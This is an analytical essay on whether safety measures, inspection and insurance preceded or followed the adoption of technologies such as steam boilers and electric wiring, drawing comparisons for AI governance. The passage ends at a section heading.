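# Did security and assurance come before or after the adoption of new technologies?

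## The claim that security has to come first, and how to test it

Societies have dealt with the hazards of new technologies through technical safeguards, product testing, inspection, insurance and law. Steam boilers got safety valves and inspectors, electrical goods got fuses and test marks, and online shops got encryption and rules for handling card numbers. Some writers on technology policy hold that a technology spreads widely only after somebody has made it safe and shown buyers that it is. Others hold that safety rules have nearly always followed accidents, and so came after the technology was already in considerable use.

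Both groups now use this history to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) will spread. If customers have always held back until they had evidence of safety, AI companies will have to supply that evidence before most of the economy uses their products. If rules have always followed accidents, AI will probably spread without rules until it causes a serious accident.

### The case for security first

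The most committed holders of the view that security has to come first run the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells a safety standard for AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf), audits against that standard, and insurance against agent failures. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, who founded the company, and Cristian Trout, who consults for it, write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, "Progress requires security." They argue that neither businesses nor the public will adopt technology they cannot trust.

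Their evidence comes mostly from three episodes in American insurance. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia, a crowded wooden city, and the insurer encouraged owners to build in brick. When electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories, which tests and certifies electrical goods. In 1959 insurers set up an institute for highway safety, which developed crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports a stronger claim, that the insurers' crash-test standards "gave birth to the modern auto industry".

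All three episodes begin with harm, though. Philadelphia's houses were already burning. By the founders' own account, demand for cars surged after the Second World War, well before 1959. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview, Kvist also puts house fires before the laboratory in the electrical story, and Dattani remarks that nobody in Philadelphia was telling people to stop building. In each case, something became safer while it grew. That reading also fits Kvist's favourite analogy, in which a racing driver wears a helmet and a seatbelt to take the corners faster. The analogy is about speed and leaves open whether the driver would have raced without them.

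A stricter version of the claim appears in Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job-seekers. According to its profile of AIUC, e-commerce did not scale until encryption put a lock icon in the browser and the card industry set rules for card data. The profile concludes that every major new technology "only scaled after the right trust-setting infrastructure showed up". Earlier, however, it describes standards rising "in parallel" with new technologies, and mass adoption of cars taking off "alongside" seat-belt mandates. The conclusion requires standards to come before mass adoption, so descriptions of the two rising together do not support it.

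Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, makes the argument without appealing to history. In testimony published by Canada's House of Commons (2026), he called distrust the "primary barrier" to better adoption of AI in the economy. He proposes premarket approval, a legal rule that forbids a company to sell a product until an authority has accepted evidence about it. Distrust is common. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But people can distrust a company and still use its product every day.

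*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the fullest statement of the security-first view, also shows a gap between what people report and what they buy. It cites surveys in which about 60% of business leaders admitted slowing their use of AI for fear of errors, and over 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. But it reports that business spending on the most capable AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents still came from older policies whose premiums did not account for the risk. A firm can slow down and still buy, so these figures are consistent. They suggest that concerns about security slowed adoption more than they prevented it.

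The company's own forecast supports the same conclusion, estimating that about $200 billion of AI's potential contribution to American output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. That is roughly a tenth of the total gain it starts from, which is 5.4% of a $36.57 trillion economy, or just under $2 trillion. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the think tank CSIS, refers in its title only to a slowdown, whereas the newsletter's claim would hold only if adoption stopped.

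Trout and colleagues do give one example of the kind the strict version requires, in which identifiable buyers held back and then bought. By their account, power companies would not put money into nuclear plants until insurance limited how much they could lose in a catastrophe.

### The case for disaster first

Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, take the opposite view, writing that "major disasters have needed to occur to spur regulation". They list the Grover Shoe Factory disaster of 1905, which led to rules for steam boilers, the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911, which led to rules on sprinklers and exits, and the sinking of the Titanic in 1912. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add the example of medicines. The United States required premarket approval of drugs only after a preparation of sulfanilamide killed more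 than 100 people in 1937. After the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961, lawmakers also required evidence that drugs work.

One version of the argument does not depend on a single catastrophe. According to Project VAIL's *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies*, personal computers, email, websites and messaging all started with little or no protection, attacks increased as use grew, and developers added security features in response. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see the same sequence in social media, where "harms accumulate first and governance catches up later".

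Almost nobody who describes this pattern likes it. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to improve AI safety without needing a catastrophe to trigger it, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification to reverse the usual order. The head of one AI company took a bleaker view, according to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who told NDTV that this person had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case because governments would then regulate.

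Brundage and colleagues, who include Trout and Dattani, say in one paper both that oversight of earlier technologies often began only after major disasters and that credible audits will unlock broader adoption of AI. These two views conflict more sharply than people who hold them tend to notice. A disaster big enough to produce a law usually requires a technology already in substantial use. If oversight came after disasters, then a great many people bought boilers, medicines and sea passages without it, so its absence didn't stop them. Both views could be true if the disasters happened after early use but before wide use, or if AI's business customers are more cautious than the buyers of earlier technologies, but either explanation needs evidence.

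### Timing, necessity and belief

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one. The timing claim is that assurance, meaning evidence of safety, existed before most people had the technology. The necessity claim is that adoption would have stalled without it. The belief claim is that people at the time thought it was needed.

Suppose that shops in two neighbouring countries start selling electric kettles in 1950, and that by 1970 half of all households in each country own one. In the first country, a testing institute opens in 1955 and stamps every kettle that passes. In the second, nobody tests kettles until 1980. The timing claim is true in the first country, where testing began fifteen years before half of households owned a kettle. The necessity claim is false, because the second country adopted kettles just as fast without testing. The manufacturers who paid for the institute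 may have believed that no family would buy an unstamped kettle, which would explain why the institute exists, but they were wrong. The institute may still have been worth the money if it prevented many fires.

History seldom provides such a convenient comparison. The nearest substitutes are countries that adopted the same technology under different rules, changes in the pace of sales when a check was introduced, or particular buyers who refused at first and then changed their minds. Statements by manufacturers and advocates, like surveys of what executives want, are good evidence of what people believe but weak evidence that security had to come first.

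The claims are easy to confuse in aviation. Brundage and colleagues write that industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, an early American aviation safety law, because they thought aircraft would not reach their "full commercial potential" unless the federal government improved safety standards. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite the same act as an example of regulation forced by deaths. Both accounts can be accurate, but neither shows how many people would have flown without the act.

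### A protection and the evidence that it works

A protection is a technical feature that reduces harm, such as a safety valve, a fuse or encryption. Assurance is evidence from testing, inspection, audit or proof that a protection or a whole system works as claimed. Verification is the part of assurance that checks a system against a stated requirement. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" in nearly the same sense, to mean confirming that a specific claim or property is true.

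Papakonstantinou and colleagues use a car to explain the difference between protection and assurance. A car built with all the best safety practices may well be safe, but a buyer cannot take the dealer's word for it. Standards, tests and certificates give the buyer assurance that the car has that protection.

Security and assurance can each exist without the other. A careful manufacturer may build a safe product but have no way to show that it is safe, so buyers may treat it no better than a careless rival's. Auditors may also approve something unsound. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for their income. In some cases, no adequate test may exist. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who testified alongside Aguirre, told the committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but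 cannot show that it is safe. If Krueger is right, premarket approval for the most capable systems would require evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce. Aguirre proposes prohibiting the most powerful systems until someone can produce that evidence, and testing narrower tools for the particular jobs they do.

The distinction matters when dating these measures, because protections and requirements may have arrived at different times. The newsletter's sentence about e-commerce groups browser encryption, which is a protection, with card-data rules, which are requirements. Insurance pays for a loss afterwards, so it is neither a protection nor assurance, although an insurer may require both before it writes a policy.

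### Six dates for each technology

Six dates, taken separately, make the competing claims testable.

| Date | What counts |
|---|---|
| First sale | The first commercial offer of the technology; prototypes and laboratory use do not count |
| First working protection | The first technical feature that reduced the harm in practice, even if few sellers used it |
| First independent check | The first test, inspection or audit by someone other than the maker or seller |
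| First binding requirement | The first law, or contract term that sellers could not escape, that demanded a protection or a check |
| First widely known serious incident | The first death, fire or large loss that people outside the trade heard about |
| Mass adoption | The point at which about half of the eventual users had the technology |

The date of mass adoption is the hardest to set. The unit differs from case to case (homes with wiring, passengers, online purchases), and the number of eventual users is known only in hindsight. For a technology that is still spreading, such as AI, any date depends on a guess about how far it will spread.

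Whether security came first can depend on whether we count from first sale or from mass adoption. The kettle institute opened five years after kettles went on sale, but fifteen years before mass adoption. Underwriters Laboratories is a real example. Insurers founded it after the first electrical fires but before most homes had electricity, so writers can cite it as evidence that disaster came first or that security did, without getting a date wrong.

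The interval between the two reference points may also be shrinking. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares the early internet with the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI agents to outside tools, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. About 15 months later, the protocol had over 70,000 potential servers, a number that internet hosts took roughly two decades to reach. Server counts measure supply, and many of these servers may have few users. Still, inspection that starts five years after first sale was early for kettles but would probably be late for a technology that spreads at that rate.

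### How famous disasters distort the sample

Writers on AI policy rely on a short list of precedents. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses thalidomide and aviation as precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that researchers studying domestic safety rules borrow from nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons from past disasters and from Ralph Nader's criticism of car makers.

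Anyone who collects cases by asking which disasters led to laws will always find that the laws came after disasters. This method leaves out technologies that never had a memorable accident because their makers installed good protection early. It also leaves out technologies that spread without any checks and did little damage.

The famous cases also draw attention to only one of the six dates, the date of a binding requirement. The Titanic already carried lifeboats when it sank in 1912. New regulations on lifeboats, safety audits and ships' radios followed the sinking, so 1912 helps to date those legal requirements but is not the year when safety at sea began.

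Security-first writers have the opposite bias. They start from institutions that still exist, such as a test mark or a crash rating, and link them to technologies that everyone now uses. They seldom include email and instant messaging, which spread with almost no protection, or products that passed every test but found no buyers. A fairer sample would pick technologies for the hazard they posed, whether or not that hazard led to a catastrophe or a famous laboratory. It would include cases with no disaster that the public remembers, such as the barriers that separate cloud-computing customers' data.

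## Steam boilers in France, Britain and the United States

France, Britain and the United States all adopted high-pressure steam boilers in the nineteenth century, but their governments dealt with boiler explosions in different ways. The French government imposed technical rules from 1823, when the country had only about two hundred steam engines. The British Parliament rejected a bill in 1817, regulated steamboats in 1852, and left factory boilers to their owners and insurers until 1902. The US Congress passed steamboat laws in 1838 and 1852, but American factory boilers had no national code until 1914.

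The comparison between the three countries is an imperfect natural experiment, because they also differed in the price of coal, the size of their industries and the places where people used steam. Most of the figures for France and Britain come from *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, by the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz.

### Why boilers burst

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. It bursts when the steam pressure exceeds what its weakest part can bear, either because the pressure has risen or because the metal has weakened. Corrosion thins the plates, and repeated changes of pressure crack them. If the water level drops too far, nothing cools the plates above the fire and they overheat. Once the shell tears, the pressure on the remaining water falls and much of it turns to steam at once, so even a small tear could wreck a building.

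Edward Marten, chief engineer of a boiler insurer in the English Midlands, collected reports of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. As Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, admits, the causes of 397 were too uncertain to classify. He attributed the rest as follows:

| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Worn-out or corroded boilers | 145 |
| Too much pressure, often because somebody had wedged or overloaded the safety valve | 137 |
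| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 |
| Low water, scale on the plates or bad setting over the fire | 114 |
| Outside causes, such as lightning | 9 |

Each cause accounts for less than a quarter of the classified explosions, so no single device could have prevented most of them. A safety valve is a weighted lid that lifts at a set pressure, but it fails if the operator adds weight. A fusible plate is a disc of soft alloy that melts when the steam gets too hot, opening a hole. Thick walls raise the bursting pressure and leave metal to spare as the boiler corrodes, but someone has to look inside to find out how much sound metal is left.

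### The French rules of 1823 and 1828

In March 1822, after the Paris press had reported explosions in Britain and the United States, the French interior minister banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of homes, which in practice kept them out of cities. According to *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* (Fressoz, 2014), the Paris health council, which favoured industry, refused to apply the ban. The minister withdrew it and asked the Academy of Sciences for a technical solution.

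The Academy's commission, which included Laplace and Ampère, recommended a second safety valve out of the workers' reach and two fusible plates. An ordinance of October 1823 made these devices compulsory and required government mining engineers to test every boiler before use and inspect it once a year.

Fressoz writes that boilers had not yet caused any accidents in France. If his account is right, France had a binding rule before its first boiler accident, which is rare in the history of safety law. But French officials were reacting to disasters abroad, and also borrowed foreign remedies. The inaccessible valve came from a British parliamentary committee of 1817. The health council had proposed fusible plates in 1819, after the explosion of an autoclave, a forerunner of the pressure cooker.

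In 1828 the mining administration added a formula for the thickness of the walls, which its journal, Annales des Mines, printed with instructions:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d is the inside diameter in centimetres, and n is the working pressure stamped on the boiler, in atmospheres (one atmosphere is the normal pressure of the air). The formula subtracts one from n because the outside air pushes back on the walls. Thickness increases with diameter because steam in a wider cylinder pushes the two halves apart over a larger area. The final 3 millimetres give the shell a minimum thickness and allow for wear.

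The official example is a boiler 80 centimetres across, stamped for 5 atmospheres. Multiplying 0.018 by 80 and then by 4 gives 5.76, and adding 3 gives a wall of 8.76 millimetres. The instructions also set a maximum of 14 millimetres, because fire damaged very thick plates. At 8 atmospheres, that maximum limited boilers to a width of 87.3 centimetres.

Before use, the boiler in the example had to withstand a water-pressure test at 12 atmospheres, three times its net working pressure of four. The plates had to be strong enough for three times the test pressure, or nine times that working pressure. Fressoz puts the margin at ten, counting from an earlier and harsher test. The engineers wanted a wide margin because they expected boilers to weaken with long use.

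Many owners ignored the rules. In 1827 the mining engineer for the Haut-Rhin, in eastern France, reported that only four of the twenty boilers in his district had fusible plates. Fressoz finds that breaches were so common that judges did not consider one enough for a conviction. Any comparison with Britain therefore tests a rule that French owners only partly followed.

### Britain's refusal and the insurers

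In 1815 a cast-iron boiler with one wall too thin exploded in London and killed many people. Marten reports that after the explosion, a British parliamentary committee of 1817 recommended wrought iron, testing, inspection and two safety valves. Parliament did not act on these proposals. Factory owners objected to inspectors on private property and argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date. They also said they already had every reason to prevent explosions, which destroyed their capital and their reputations.

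Rules were harder to introduce where many boilers were already in use. Britain had thousands by 1817. Forcing owners to rebuild them would have been impractical, but exempting them would have given existing firms an advantage over new ones. Fressoz argues that France could act early because it had so few engines. When few engines are in use, fewer people have a reason to resist regulation, though this does not create the will to regulate.

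In 1854, after more explosions and with the Home Office threatening to set standards, the engineer William Fairbairn and other Manchester industrialists founded the Manchester Steam Users Association. It sent a qualified engineer to each member five times a year. Fairbairn refused to offer insurance because he feared that owners who expected compensation would take less care. The association never attracted many members, and in the 1860s it looked after fewer than 2,000 boilers.

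Its chief engineer left in 1859 to found the Steam Boiler Insurance Company, which combined inspection with insurance. By 1865 the company covered more than 10,000 boilers, and by the 1880s insurers covered about half of the boilers in Britain. The company charged 20 shillings a year for each boiler, of which 17 paid for inspection and 3 for insurance. Even so, far more owners bought inspection when it came with insurance.

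### American steamboats and factories

In the United States, the worst early accidents happened on steamboats. In an essay from the early 1990s (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson cites an official estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one bill, said that he had never had an accident and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order.

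The 1838 law provided for the inspection of steamboat boilers. But Leveson writes that the laws before 1852 set no criteria for inspection and no qualifications for engineers, and that explosions did not decline. She credits the 1852 law, which created the first federal agency to regulate private business, with reducing accidents. But in 1865 the boiler of the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,000 people on board, over five times the number allowed. More than 1,500 probably died, according to Thomson's *Learning from Ignorance* (2013). Mechanics had just replaced part of a bulging boiler plate with a thinner patch.

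These laws did not cover factories. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866 with a model like the British insurers', but Fressoz writes that it attracted too few customers to reduce the risk nationally. In 1905, a boiler explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory killed 58 people. Schneier and Ottenheimer use this explosion to show that disasters lead to rules. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier, and investigators blamed a hidden defect.

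After another shoe factory exploded in 1906, Massachusetts adopted strict boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then wrote the national code of 1914, which most states later made law.

Set side by side, the dates show how differently the three countries proceeded.

| Factory boilers, unless stated | France | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First widely known explosion | None before the rules, according to Fressoz | London, 1815 | Steamboats, from 1816 |
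| First independent checks | Required from 1823 | Owners' association, 1854 | Insurer, 1866 |
| First national steamboat rules | 1823 | 1852 | 1838 |
| First national rules or code | 1823 | 1902 | 1914 |
| Mass adoption | Between the 1860s and 1880s | Before the 1860s | Unclear |

Mass adoption here means reaching half of the highest later figure that Fressoz gives. That highest figure is about 100,000 boilers for France in the early twentieth century and 120,000 for Britain in the late 1880s. France had about 25,000 steam engines in the 1860s and 60,000 in the 1880s. Britain already had about 80,000 in the 1860s.

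Security and assurance came before adoption in France but not in British factories, where most owners installed boilers before any outsider offered to inspect them. The British case also contradicts the claim that adoption depended on security and assurance. This may be partly because owners chose the boilers, while workers and neighbours faced much of the danger.

James Watt, whose own engines used low pressure, campaigned against high-pressure steam. Leveson writes that his campaign and some well-publicised accidents slowed its adoption in England.

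### Explosion rates

In the 1860s, after four decades of very different policies, France and Britain each averaged about 6 explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers. The rate for insured British boilers was about 2.

The French figures come from official statistics, but nobody took a full census of British boilers. Insurers' estimates for the 1860s range from 80,000 to 90,000, so the British explosion rate varies by about a tenth depending on which estimate is used. The count of British explosions is also incomplete. Marten notes that most explosions of one common type of colliery boiler went unrecorded because they seldom did enough damage to attract attention. The true British rate was therefore probably higher than the recorded one, and the French rules may have achieved more than the equal averages suggest.

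The low rate for insured boilers may partly reflect which boilers were insured, since owners who paid for inspection may have been more careful to begin with, and insurers could turn away bad boilers. Inspection probably explains some of the difference between 2 and 6, but it is impossible to tell how much from these figures. The fall in British explosions and casualties in the 1870s is further evidence for inspection, because it happened as insurance spread and even though the use of steam was growing. However, better and cheaper steel also became available in those years, so inspection may not account for the whole decline.

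Fressoz also compares four countries between 1882 and 1892. The explosions and deaths are per 10,000 boilers and appear to be annual averages. The last column is deaths per explosion.

| Country | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |

By then France had dropped its thickness formula, so the table cannot show whether thick walls worked. Britain and France had nearly the same explosion rate, but the average French explosion killed about twice as many people. Differences in what officials and insurers counted as an explosion could explain some of that gap.

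The British average also combines very different explosion rates. If the insured half of British boilers still had 2 explosions per 10,000, the uninsured half must have had nearly 8, well above the French average.

The American rate was about four times the British and nine times the German. Weak regulation is one possible reason, but many American boilers were poor machines in remote sawmills, where almost nobody supervised them. Fressoz concludes that no system of rules or insurance determined safety by itself.

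### Why inspection did more than thick walls

French boilers had inspections as well as thick walls, but the inspections were less frequent and less thorough than those of British insurers. A French mining engineer came once a year, looked at the outside and checked that the required devices were in place. A British insurer's engineer came five times a year, went inside the boiler on one of those visits, recorded how far corrosion had advanced and proposed repairs.

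A thick boiler wall delays failure from corrosion, but the owner still needs a way to know when corrosion has used up the extra thickness. It also gives little protection against low water. An inspector who measures corrosion can have a plate replaced before it fails. Insurers could also influence owners through premiums, which they set mainly by the age of the boiler.

France's safety record under the formula was unimpressive. Mining engineers investigated 58 explosions between 1827 and 1848, or two to three a year. France had roughly 3,000 industrial steam engines in 1838, which implies about 9 explosions a year per 10,000 engines. The estimate is crude because the number of engines rose steeply over the period and some of the explosions may have been on steamboats. Still, it does not suggest that the years of the strictest rules were safer than the 1860s.

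Evidence about the causes of boiler explosions came from people with a stake in who was blamed. British insurers wanted courts to hold owners responsible, since that gave owners a reason to buy a policy. In the 1850s they blamed workers for only about one explosion in ten. French mining engineers blamed workers for a third. Fressoz points out that a badly maintained boiler reflected badly on the engineer who was supposed to have inspected it. Even so, the engineers attributed the other two thirds to faults of construction or maintenance.

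By the 1860s French manufacturers also complained that the thickness formula made no allowance for better metal, so a maker who paid for stronger plates had to make them just as thick. A decree of January 1865 abolished both the thickness requirement and the annual visit by a mining engineer, keeping only the second safety valve and a water-level indicator. French owners began to form inspection associations on the Manchester model. From 1880 the government required a yearly inspection inside and out, but did not specify who should carry it out.

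### Did the rules slow French adoption?

French industrialists said that they did, and Britain certainly had far more engines. The formula also required a lot of metal. The Manchester association recommended a safety margin of five, about half the French one. With half the margin and the same 3-millimetre allowance, the boiler in the official example would have had a wall 5.88 millimetres thick instead of 8.76, about a third less.

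In 1860, before a free-trade treaty, the French government asked manufacturers about foreign competition. Boiler makers said their British rivals produced boilers 30 to 40 percent more cheaply. They blamed the price of coal, iron and copper, and the larger, better-equipped British workshops. Fressoz reports that they did not blame the safety rules. The thicker plates the rules required must have raised costs somewhat, but the makers were evidently more concerned about other disadvantages.

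Demand for steam power was also lower in France, where coal cost more and there was less industry to use the engines. But expensive coal gave French owners a reason to choose high-pressure engines, which burned less of it. They adopted these engines quickly, while British manufacturers kept Watt's low-pressure design for longer. The French rules applied to high-pressure boilers, so if they had been a serious obstacle, we would expect France to have adopted high-pressure engines more slowly than Britain.

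The formula may even have encouraged one invention, because it required thicker walls for wider boilers and so gave makers a reason to avoid large vessels. After 1850 the French engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water in narrow tubes, which he advertised as explosion-proof. The Royal Navy was fitting his boilers to its cruisers in the 1890s. The rules probably raised the cost of a French boiler somewhat without doing much to hold back steam power.

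### Rules as permission to operate

Fressoz argues that the French government wanted to protect industry from angry neighbours, as well as to protect the neighbours from explosions. His best evidence concerns gas lighting, which France regulated at the same time. In the early 1820s the engineer Antoine Pauwels built a gasometer, a tank for storing gas, in a wealthy part of Paris. It was ten times the size of the largest in London, and residents fought to have it removed.

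The government asked the Academy of Sciences for safety measures and never considered demolishing Pauwels's plant. Some academicians wanted to spare the plant but keep future gasworks out of cities. Others replied that this would put one industry under two laws. The rules of 1824 therefore set no limit on tank size, and tanks like Pauwels's became legal in towns throughout France. Britain had rejected boiler rules partly to avoid treating old and new equipment differently. In Paris, the same concern led to a rule lenient enough to allow Pauwels's plant, the most controversial in the country.

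The rules also depended partly on what inspectors could check. Officials removed measures that needed constant supervision and kept physical devices that an inspector could see in one visit.

A rule can legitimise a technology and still make it safer. French gasworks had guide rods and fireproof roofs while some in London stored gas in old beer barrels. London did not set up a board to oversee its gasworks until 1872, seven years after an explosion killed 12 people.

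The French boiler rules replaced a ban, so they may have given city factories permission they would otherwise have lacked. This is the best evidence from steam that security makes adoption possible, but it is limited because the Paris health council had already refused to enforce the ban.

### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson used boilers as a warning to engineers who were using computers to control dangerous machinery. She argued that boiler design had lagged behind engine design, as software engineering lagged behind computer hardware. Inventors added valves and fusible plugs before anyone understood how boilers failed, and explosions continued to increase. Designers assumed that operators would be careful, but owners often employed poorly trained workers and had a financial reason to override the safety devices. After an explosion, people usually blamed the operator rather than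 the designer.

Her software equivalent of the fusible plug is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where duplicate parts tend to fail at random and so seldom fail together. N-version programming protects against software errors only if the teams make different mistakes, and experiments had cast doubt on whether they do. The parallel is good because in both cases people trusted a protection without testing the assumption behind it.

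The comparison between boilers and software is weaker when it comes to inspection. Boilers corrode at different rates, so inspectors have to examine each one repeatedly. Software does not corrode, and every copy of a program has the same faults from the start, so a thorough check before release can cover all the copies, at least until the next update. Software already in use is also easier to fix, because a developer can often send users a correction, whereas nobody could thicken the walls of a boiler already in a factory.

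Leveson also argues that safe high-pressure steam required a deeper scientific foundation, but the insurers' results suggest that boilers could be made much safer without one. Marten writes that as late as 1866, a jury's verdict on an explosion in Leicester reflected the mistaken theory that steam could break down into explosive gases. Yet insured boilers already exploded at about a third of the average rate. Inspectors didn't need a correct theory of steam to find a corroded plate, because a trained person can see corrosion, whereas many software faults show no sign until the program fails.

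## Electric lighting and wiring

Early electric lighting caused fires in buildings and deaths in the street. Fire insurers had to pay for the burnt buildings, and in New York they issued wiring rules in October 1881, within two years of the city's first electric street lights. Insurers had no comparable stake in the deaths, which came from high-voltage lines strung on poles. City officials began taking those lines down in earnest only in 1889, after several people had died.

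### How wires burned buildings and killed people

The arc lamp came into commercial use before the light bulb. In an arc lamp, current jumps a gap between two carbon rods and heats their tips until they glow. The intense light suited streets and factories better than homes. Companies connected the lamps one after another along a single wire, so the voltages added up. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire, or through a person who touches one. In his November 1889 article *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, the inventor Thomas Edison, whose company sold a rival system, wrote that each lamp needed 50 volts and a circuit usually had 40 lamps, so the line carried 2,000 volts. Four circuits of ten lamps would have needed only 500 volts each, but two and a half times as much copper. Edison's own underground mains in New York never exceeded 220 volts.

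Fires started differently, and low-voltage systems could cause them too. A wire carrying a current gives off heat at the rate

P = I²R

where I is the current and R is the resistance of the wire. Doubling the current quadruples the heat. If two bare wires touch, the current takes a short cut past the lamps and can rise until the wires set fire to whatever is near them. Current can also arc across a damp or damaged spot, and arc lamps dropped sparks and pieces of hot carbon.

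A fuse is a short piece of metal that melts when the current gets too high, which breaks the circuit. It doesn't protect against a loose joint, which can overheat while carrying an ordinary current. *Some History of Residential Wiring Practices in the U.S.* (Dini, 2006) notes that people could also defeat the protection by screwing in a fuse with too high a rating or bridging a blown one with a penny, much as boiler operators added weight to a safety valve. American rules did not require tamper-resistant fuses in new installations until November 1941.

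Insulation keeps current away from wood, pipes and people. Early electricians used rubber with a cotton covering, and ran the wires through porcelain tubes where they crossed walls and floors, because damp and rubbing could wear the covering away. Heat also damaged rubber, so the 1897 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* allowed only 54 amperes in a rubber-covered wire of a size that could carry 77 in a weatherproof covering. Under the same code, electricians were to treat every wire as bare, however well insulated.

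Burying a line put it out of reach and kept it from falling on other wires, but could not prevent short circuits. Edison described one near Wall Street, where two of his own underground conductors, operating at only 110 volts, touched. The current melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones above.

### The wiring rules of 1881 and 1882

The Brush Electric Light Company opened a power station on West 25th Street in New York in 1880 and lit parts of Fifth Avenue, 14th Street and 34th Street with arc lamps, according to a history by the city's public university, CUNY. One New York factory had used Edison's bulbs since January 1881, according to a customer's letter reproduced on the engineering history site ETHW.

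On 5 May 1881 the New York Post, in *Fire from Electric Wires*, reported an accident that had alarmed insurance men. The next day Edison wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, a textbook that quotes his letter, reports at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of that year. In *125 and Counting*, Earley (2021) describes what appear to be the same fires, which struck 23 of the 65 New England mills that one group of insurers covered.

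The New York underwriters adopted their rules on 19 October 1881. The full text appears in Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999), a short history from an electrical training company. The underwriters required:

- wires with 50% more conductivity than the lamps needed
- two coats of approved insulating material
- fixed distances between wires, and an arrangement that surveyors could easily inspect
- glass globes around arc lamps, to catch sparks and falling carbon
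- a switch where the supply entered the building, to cut it off when the lights were not in use

The margin in the first rule was useful even without a fuse. Raising a wire's conductivity by half cuts its resistance to two thirds, so the same current produces a third less heat.

These rules came after the first sales and the first fires, but nearly a year before Edison's Pearl Street power station began supplying homes and businesses in lower Manhattan in September 1882. The National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted the New York rules for the whole country that year.

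Britain followed much the same order. Godalming, in Surrey, had a public electricity supply in 1881, according to Installer Online's *The story so far*. An insurer, the Phoenix Fire Office, published wiring rules in February 1882. In June the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians issued its own, *Rules and Regulations for the Prevention of Fire Risks*. The society called fuses "of the very essence of safety" and wanted them to keep every conductor below 150°F (66°C). It said nobody indoors should be exposed to shocks from alternating current above 60 volts. It allowed bare wires over rooftops if they hung at least seven feet clear.

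Most insurers ignored the engineers' rules at first. *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations*, published by the IET, the society's modern successor, counts at least 26 competing sets of British rules by 1899. An electrician wiring a house had to satisfy both the electricity supplier and the householder's insurer. By 1916 more than 50 insurers had adopted the engineers' rules.

### How the insurers enforced their rules

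Fire insurers lost money if bad wiring burned down a building they covered, so the New York underwriters told owners to apply for permission before using electric light. Owners had to state the number and kind of lamps and supply a sample of the wire at least three feet long, with an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry. An inspector could then compare the finished work with the rules.

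Inspection was soon routine. In May 1883 Edison wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters asking for a copy of the form it used when it approved an electric company's wiring.

The 1881 rules did not mention premiums. Insurers generally enforce a standard by making it a condition of cover, charging safer customers less, or refusing to pay a customer who broke the terms (Trout, 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). The documents on New York in the 1880s show the application and the inspection more clearly than any discount. But an owner who needed fire insurance had good reason to comply, whatever the exact penalty.

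Electric companies cared about the underwriters' opinion. The Edison Electric Light Company complained in its *Bulletin #1* of January 1882 that fires from arc lights had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people" and that it would suffer until its own system had proved itself. In a May 1883 letter to William A. Anderson, Edison regretted that the underwriters could not give him a written endorsement of his work on preventing fires. The following month, in a letter to Charles Edward Chinnock, he passed on a suggestion from the underwriters' secretary that Edison's men go at once to any fire in the district and make sure nobody blamed their wires.

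None of this gave insurers much influence over the lines outside. Lighting companies owned the street lines, which endangered telegraph workers and passers-by. When a line killed one of them, the fire insurer of a nearby shop owed nothing. The shop's owner could fix the indoor wiring to satisfy an inspector, but had no right to touch the poles in the street.

### New York's overhead lines

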